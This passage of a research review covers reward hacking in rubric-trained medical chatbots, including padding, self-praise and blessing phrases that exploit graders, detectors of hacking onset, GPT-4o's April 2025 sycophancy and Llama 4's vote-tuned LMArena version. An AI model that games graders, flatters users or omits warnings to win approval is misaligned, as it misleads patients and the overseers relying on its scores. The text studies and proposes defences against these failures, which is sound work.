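Both judges almost always preferred the trained policy in writing, and they also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. A developer who tried this training method on general prompts and looked at overall preferences would conclude that it works, with no warning that it makes medical answers worse.

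The rubrics may explain part of the difference. Naming an item without analyzing it earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and none in science. Adding relevant material that nobody had asked for earned points in every domain, from 10.8 in science to 22.7 in medicine. Medical rubrics therefore rewarded both kinds of padding the most. But the four domains differ in their tasks as well as their rubrics, and the researchers do not establish why writing improved.

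Answers can also get worse in some respects while judges prefer them overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers in all four domains on the same general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. These scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and rose by 16.0 in writing. Dialogue answers thus became more repetitive, even though the judges liked them better overall. In science, the trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges reached opposite verdicts because they weighed those qualities differently.

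All of these judges were language models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians on the consensus criteria nearly as well as physicians agree with one another, but that check used HealthBench's existing answers, not 10,000-character answers from a policy trained to earn rubric points. The judges also disagreed about whether the remedy worked. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. Clinicians would need to compare such answers to establish how much worse the trained policies are, and whether ProRubric's policy is worse than the untrained model.

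### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If many rubrics include the phrase "well organized", opening every answer with a bulleted list earns reward on all those questions, at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes some criteria at random each time it calculates a reward. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Testing uses the full rubric.

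Randomly removing criteria makes an answer's lead vary more if it comes from one criterion than if it is spread across many. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers lead by 5 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should learn single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

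They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track its progress. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Without dropout, GPT-4o-mini's score for Qwen3-8B kept rising to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The table shows Claude's scores.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
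|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the late decline but hardly changed the best medical score. Ordinary training, if stopped at its peak, would still have beaten the late average with dropout, though finding that peak requires the more expensive grader. The medical gains also varied, with a 4B model gaining up to 3 points and a 1.7B model gaining 1.7 points at the lower rate and nothing at the higher one. Removing 60% of the criteria made the 8B model slightly worse than no dropout. A rival method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, also did slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because those are the criteria the policy is learning to game.

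Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues improved their results by removing similar criteria together. No version of dropout can add a criterion the rubric lacks. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the study doesn't show whether judges without rubrics would have liked the answers better.

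### Detecting the problem during training

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

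$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer. The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy comes to write, unprompted, the way it writes when it has the rubric. Those answers make a good target, since even the starting model scored 0.75 from the panel when it had the rubric, compared with 0.25 without it.

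The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four main training runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak grader, the gap levelled off or reversed mid-training while the training reward was still rising. Using the gap to decide when to stop training brought a modest gain. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

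The signal can reveal that a policy has begun to exploit the grader, but not that the rubric itself leads to worse answers, because it compares the policy with the rubric's own standard. Under the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, yet the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model's medical answers.

Detection methods are hard to evaluate without knowing when hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this by building a known flaw into the reward. In their testbed, CHERRL, one model grades answers normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a particular irrelevant feature. The model being tested is trained on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately. Hacking begins when the total diverges from the normal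 grade and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions with four such bonuses, one at a time. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Phrases that bless or wish the user well | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
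| Praise of the answer itself | 460 | 36.1 |

A bonus for a particular format led to no hacking on these questions. The policy was quicker to exploit features that already tended to accompany good answers early in training. It took much longer to learn that self-praise, which more often accompanied poor answers, was rewarded. Self-praise then did the most damage and was the only feature to push the score below the starting model's. A developer checking this run during its first 400 steps would have found nothing wrong.

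Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. The agent receives the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what changed, and narrows down when the change began. In the three HealthBench runs, its best version's estimate was off by five to seven steps. Across all six runs, including three on instruction-following, the average error was 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six. Every run contained one planted flaw, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle a real grader's many overlapping biases.

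## The mismatch in deployed chatbots

Researchers who train a policy in an experiment know what they rewarded, but outsiders usually see only a released chatbot's behaviour and have to guess at the reward behind it. The best-documented exception is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025, withdrew it within days, and published two accounts of what went wrong.

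### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its written statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The signals' relative weights shape the resulting model.

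The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The combined model then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Its results were generally good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so this check was not independent of the training, and a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would be expected to pass it.

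The doubts came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who talk with each candidate model before release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it.

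The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

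### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second account, published on May 2, it gave an early assessment that several changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

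A constructed example shows how changes that each look harmless can together do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by $(1-w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$. Suppose also that the starting model writes the two answers equally often and training reaches the exact solution with $\beta = 0.1$.

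| Weight on user feedback | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 88% |

If a single change raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the chatbot still gives the candid answer most of the time, but two such changes together make it flatter the user more often than not. OpenAI has not published its weights or reward scores, so the example shows only that its explanation is plausible.

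This is still the clearest case in general chat. The developer itself identified a reward that drew on generic preferences, said which way it erred, and judged the result by a separate written standard, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes a definition of sycophancy very close to reward hacking, in which a model exploits quirks in its human evaluators to look preferable instead of improving its answers.

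However, the public evidence doesn't show that the thumbs signal alone caused the problem. OpenAI named several changes but published no comparison between models trained with and without each one. It also released no training curves, so nobody outside the company can tell whether quality rose before it fell, as it does in over-optimization.

Users also complained that the model had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* notes, so the episode doesn't divide lay people neatly from experts. The A/B test may have involved too few people, or its averages may have hidden a dissatisfied minority. Users may also enjoy flattery in one reply but tire of it after fifty, which would fit OpenAI's first explanation. Similarly, many habits of the counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained did no harm until they appeared in every reply.

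OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users eventually tire of, but it would help less with medical advice, because a user can remain satisfied for years with an answer that left out a danger.

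### Llama 4 and the public vote

In the same month, a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 showed how much a chatbot's manner can affect public votes on Arena, also called LMArena. Willison, in *Llama 4*, quotes Meta's launch announcement, which advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That score put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

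Meta released a different version to the public. Users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the LMArena answers. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and adding the public version to its ranking. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also announced changes to its rules in the statement.

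Meta's conduct can be read more charitably, because it had labelled the model as experimental and LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta did not tell readers that the score came from a model they couldn't download.

LMArena can also correct its ranking for style. Corrections of this kind usually add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

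$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + \gamma \cdot (s_i - s_j)\big),$$

where $s_i$ records countable features of an answer, such as its length or amount of bold text, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of those features on votes. The remaining score $r_i$ is then the model's strength with those features held equal. With this correction switched on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports.

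The public version did much worse. AI News reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap between the two Mavericks is larger than the effect of the style correction, perhaps because the correction covers only features that someone has chosen to count, and chattiness is hard to count. But the two versions may also have differed in substance, so style may not explain the whole gap.

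Meta said that it had optimized the experimental model "for conversationality" but did not say which data or reward it had used. LMArena's phrase about human preference could mean that Meta trained on votes, trained on a reward model or picked the most likeable of several candidates. The episode is good evidence that customizing a model for public votes can raise its rank considerably. Nobody published expert ratings of the two versions, so it doesn't show that the customized model gave worse answers than the public one.

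### When clinicians vote

If lay voters reward an answer's manner, one remedy is to let only clinicians vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a site that does this. Clinicians sign in with professional credentials, ask their own question, read answers from two randomly chosen models, and choose one answer, a tie or neither. By November 1, 2025, the site had collected 1,571 preferences among 12 models from 357 clinicians.

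Clinicians ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The researchers did not calculate how closely this ranking agrees with the public one, but the two overlap somewhat at the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public's favourite in April 2025, moved up to first among clinicians after a correction for style. The paper's tables of the overall ranking omit this model, so its position here comes from the text.

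Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their votes. GPT-4o-mini sorted the reasons into categories:

- About a third concerned depth and detail.
- About a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity.
- About a tenth concerned references and up-to-date guidelines.
- The rest concerned presentation and clarity, or fitted no category.

The paper's abstract ranks clarity above accuracy among the reasons clinicians cited, but its results section ranks accuracy second, so the order below first place is uncertain. In medicine, "depth and detail" is a substantive reason to prefer an answer. One clinician, for example, preferred an answer because its instructions covered the possibility that the patient had psoriasis.

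Formatting influenced clinicians as well. With other features held equal, an answer whose lead in bold text was one standard deviation above average had about a 65% chance of winning against an equally strong model. With the same lead in lists, the chance was about 40%. In the analysis by Movva and colleagues, Arena's voters rewarded headings, lists and bold text as a group. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because bold text and lists tend to occur together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

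Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the others. Length had no significant effect after controlling for formatting and for which chatbot wrote the answer. Correcting for style also left the ranking mostly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.96 with the original. Clinicians may therefore be less swayed by style than the public. They also take longer to decide, averaging 2.5 minutes, whereas Wu and colleagues say that LMArena's users typically spend a few seconds.

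Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could still favour a persuasive answer that is wrong, and their site doesn't collect separate ratings that would reveal this. A larger platform, MOOVE, collects such ratings. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded votes by more than 736 clinicians on answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

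In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician voted and rated both answers in full. The next table compares the chosen answer's rating with the rejected answer's.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

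Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, but their figures support a narrower claim. When clinicians rated one answer as less harmful than the other, they voted for it 93% of the time. When they rated one as more accurate, they voted for it 97% of the time. Part of this agreement may be a halo effect, in which people give higher ratings to whatever they have chosen, but the votes clearly didn't favor less safe answers.

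In about two comparisons out of five (the middle column), the clinician saw no difference in harmlessness, so something else decided the vote. Presumably both answers were often safe, and choosing the clearer one was reasonable. But a reward model trained on the votes gets the same label whether the chosen answer was safer or only better written.

The researchers compared how well two groups of features predicted the votes. A model using accuracy and harmlessness reached a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.551, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, and all the features together reached 0.731. Adding either group to the other improves the score by less than 0.2, so the two overlap heavily. Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features. That label is hard to accept for completeness, because an answer that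 is missing a warning is both incomplete and unsafe.

The link between preference and safety looks weaker when whole models are compared. GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred model but failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third. Across the 12 models in the published table, preference and harmlessness failures are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). The paper prints −0.61 beside a chart of the same relationship, but its table doesn't reproduce that figure. The models tested also varied by specialty, and some received many difficult image questions, such as electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A model could therefore rank high on preference and still have a high failure rate because it faced harder cases.

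### HealthBench Professional

Physicians' written criteria are a stricter standard than their votes. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) applies such criteria to 525 tasks of the kind that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. The tasks cover consultations about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Each contains a conversation that a physician wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each task.

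The benchmark is deliberately hard. Its makers selected from 15,079 candidates so that cases difficult for recent OpenAI models were about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot satisfies 60% of what clinicians expect in daily use. The selection may also disadvantage OpenAI's models relative to others, because it favored cases that were hard for them.

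Scores are adjusted for answer length because training on rubrics can make answers much longer. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent evaluation of 22 models, applied the adjustment to each answer before averaging. It had every model answer each task eight times and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. The table gives scores by task type for four leading models and the median of the evaluation's top ten.

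| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of the top ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decision-making. This could mean that training taught them a good manner more thoroughly than good judgment, or that the communication tasks were easier or their rubrics more lenient. Only 32 of the 1,034 tasks across the evaluation's five benchmarks were communication tasks.

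Of the eight types of criteria, those about gathering information and asking for clarification had the lowest median pass rate, 66.1%, compared with 72.4% for medical accuracy. Seven of the ten models did worst on them. Annotators in one of the preference datasets that Movva and colleagues studied favoured direct advice over clarifying questions, so generic preferences could have contributed to this weakness, but no developer has published the evidence needed to confirm it.

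The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Korean company NAVER, gives HealthBench scores without the length adjustment. The team fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on medical questions and simulated consultations, partly with rubric rewards. In its thinking mode, the model's HealthBench Professional score rose from 41.97 to 59.18. On HealthBench's hard subset it reached 51.48, the highest unadjusted score in a comparison that included proprietary models.

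These figures can't be compared with those from *InclusionMed*, and without the adjustment it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from longer answers. The team did check for another side effect. It cites earlier work in which rubric training raised a model's score on the hard subset from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its score on difficult multiple-choice medical questions from 22.41 to 17.55. KMed-31B matched or slightly exceeded its base model's scores on four such tests.

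### Physicians' ratings of ChatGPT

Some field evidence suggests the mismatch is shrinking. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company works with over 260 physicians, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers. Their comments become rubrics that researchers use to measure the models.

OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users receive, above both the physicians and the older models on accuracy, communication, completeness and the other criteria. It also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often.

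The result is good evidence that a chatbot for the general public can satisfy experts. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI achieved this, because the company credits both more capable models and the physicians' work without separating the two. OpenAI also doesn't state whether it used the rubrics as a training reward or only as a test. If they were a reward, favourable rubric scores would need the same caution as a thumbs-up rating in the GPT-4o case. This problem would affect the panel's direct comparison less.

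OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one factual problem flagged by automated monitors fell by 71% in two months. The company gives only the relative change, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, which would have very different consequences at billions of messages a week.

### Sycophancy and omissions in medical answers

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode mention risks to mental health but give no figures for medical harm. Researchers have begun to test released models for medical sycophancy. *MedOmni-45°* uses 1,804 medical questions to test how models respond when a prompt includes a misleading hint. A model counts as sycophantic if it follows the hint instead of the facts.

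Such a test also needs to ask the same questions without hints. If a model answers 80% correctly without hints and 60% with them, the hints account for 20 percentage points of the errors and ignorance for the other 20. It is still unclear why the hints lower accuracy. The model may have learned from human ratings that agreement pleases people, or it may have learned to trust information in the prompt, which is usually useful.

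Unlike flattery, a missing warning leaves no trace in the text. Gringras, a physician at Harvard, argues that the usual safety benchmarks overlook such omissions because they count harmful statements and treat an answer without any as safe. Gringras's test, IatroBench, uses 60 clinical scenarios and scores each answer twice, from 0 to 3 for harm in what it says and from 0 to 4 for harm in what it omits. The warm answer about cold medicine in the constructed example would do well on the first scale because everything in it is true, but worse on the second because it doesn't mention the acetaminophen.

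Gringras attributes such omissions partly to training, arguing that the language models that judge answers during development share the benchmarks' blind spot. This would be a separate proxy mismatch from the one caused by laypeople's preferences. The explanation fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that weak graders often gave credit for content that an answer only implied. But it is a claim about companies' internal methods, which outsiders can't inspect.

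### What outsiders cannot see

Companies publish little about how they train their chatbots, even when they release the finished model. For Llama 4, *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the stages after pretraining as supervised learning, reinforcement learning and DPO. The list doesn't show who chose between the answers, what instructions they had or which answers the reward model scored highly.

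The available descriptions can conflict. According to the same article, the training data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, includes a statement that Meta used no data from its other products and that humans created no new data for the model. Read literally, this would rule out newly collected human preferences, though it may not apply to the experimental version on LMArena. The report gives Meta no points for disclosing its largest public datasets.

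A chatbot's behaviour depends on its system prompt and memory as well as its training. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy overnight by changing the system prompt, before it replaced the model. Someone who compared the chatbot's answers before and after this change would have seen an improvement and might have attributed it to retraining. Memory can make the same model behave differently with different users.

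The cases that become public are probably also unrepresentative, because they tend to be the ones that lay people can detect. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Maverick's missing emojis, but a patient who receives a friendly answer that omits a drug interaction has no reason to complain and may well press thumbs-up. Many of the mismatches that matter most to a physician are therefore less likely to become public.

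GPT-4o's sycophancy is well documented, but only OpenAI has the data to test how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to it. OpenAI could retrain the April model without that signal, keep the other changes, and compare the two models. It has not published such an experiment.
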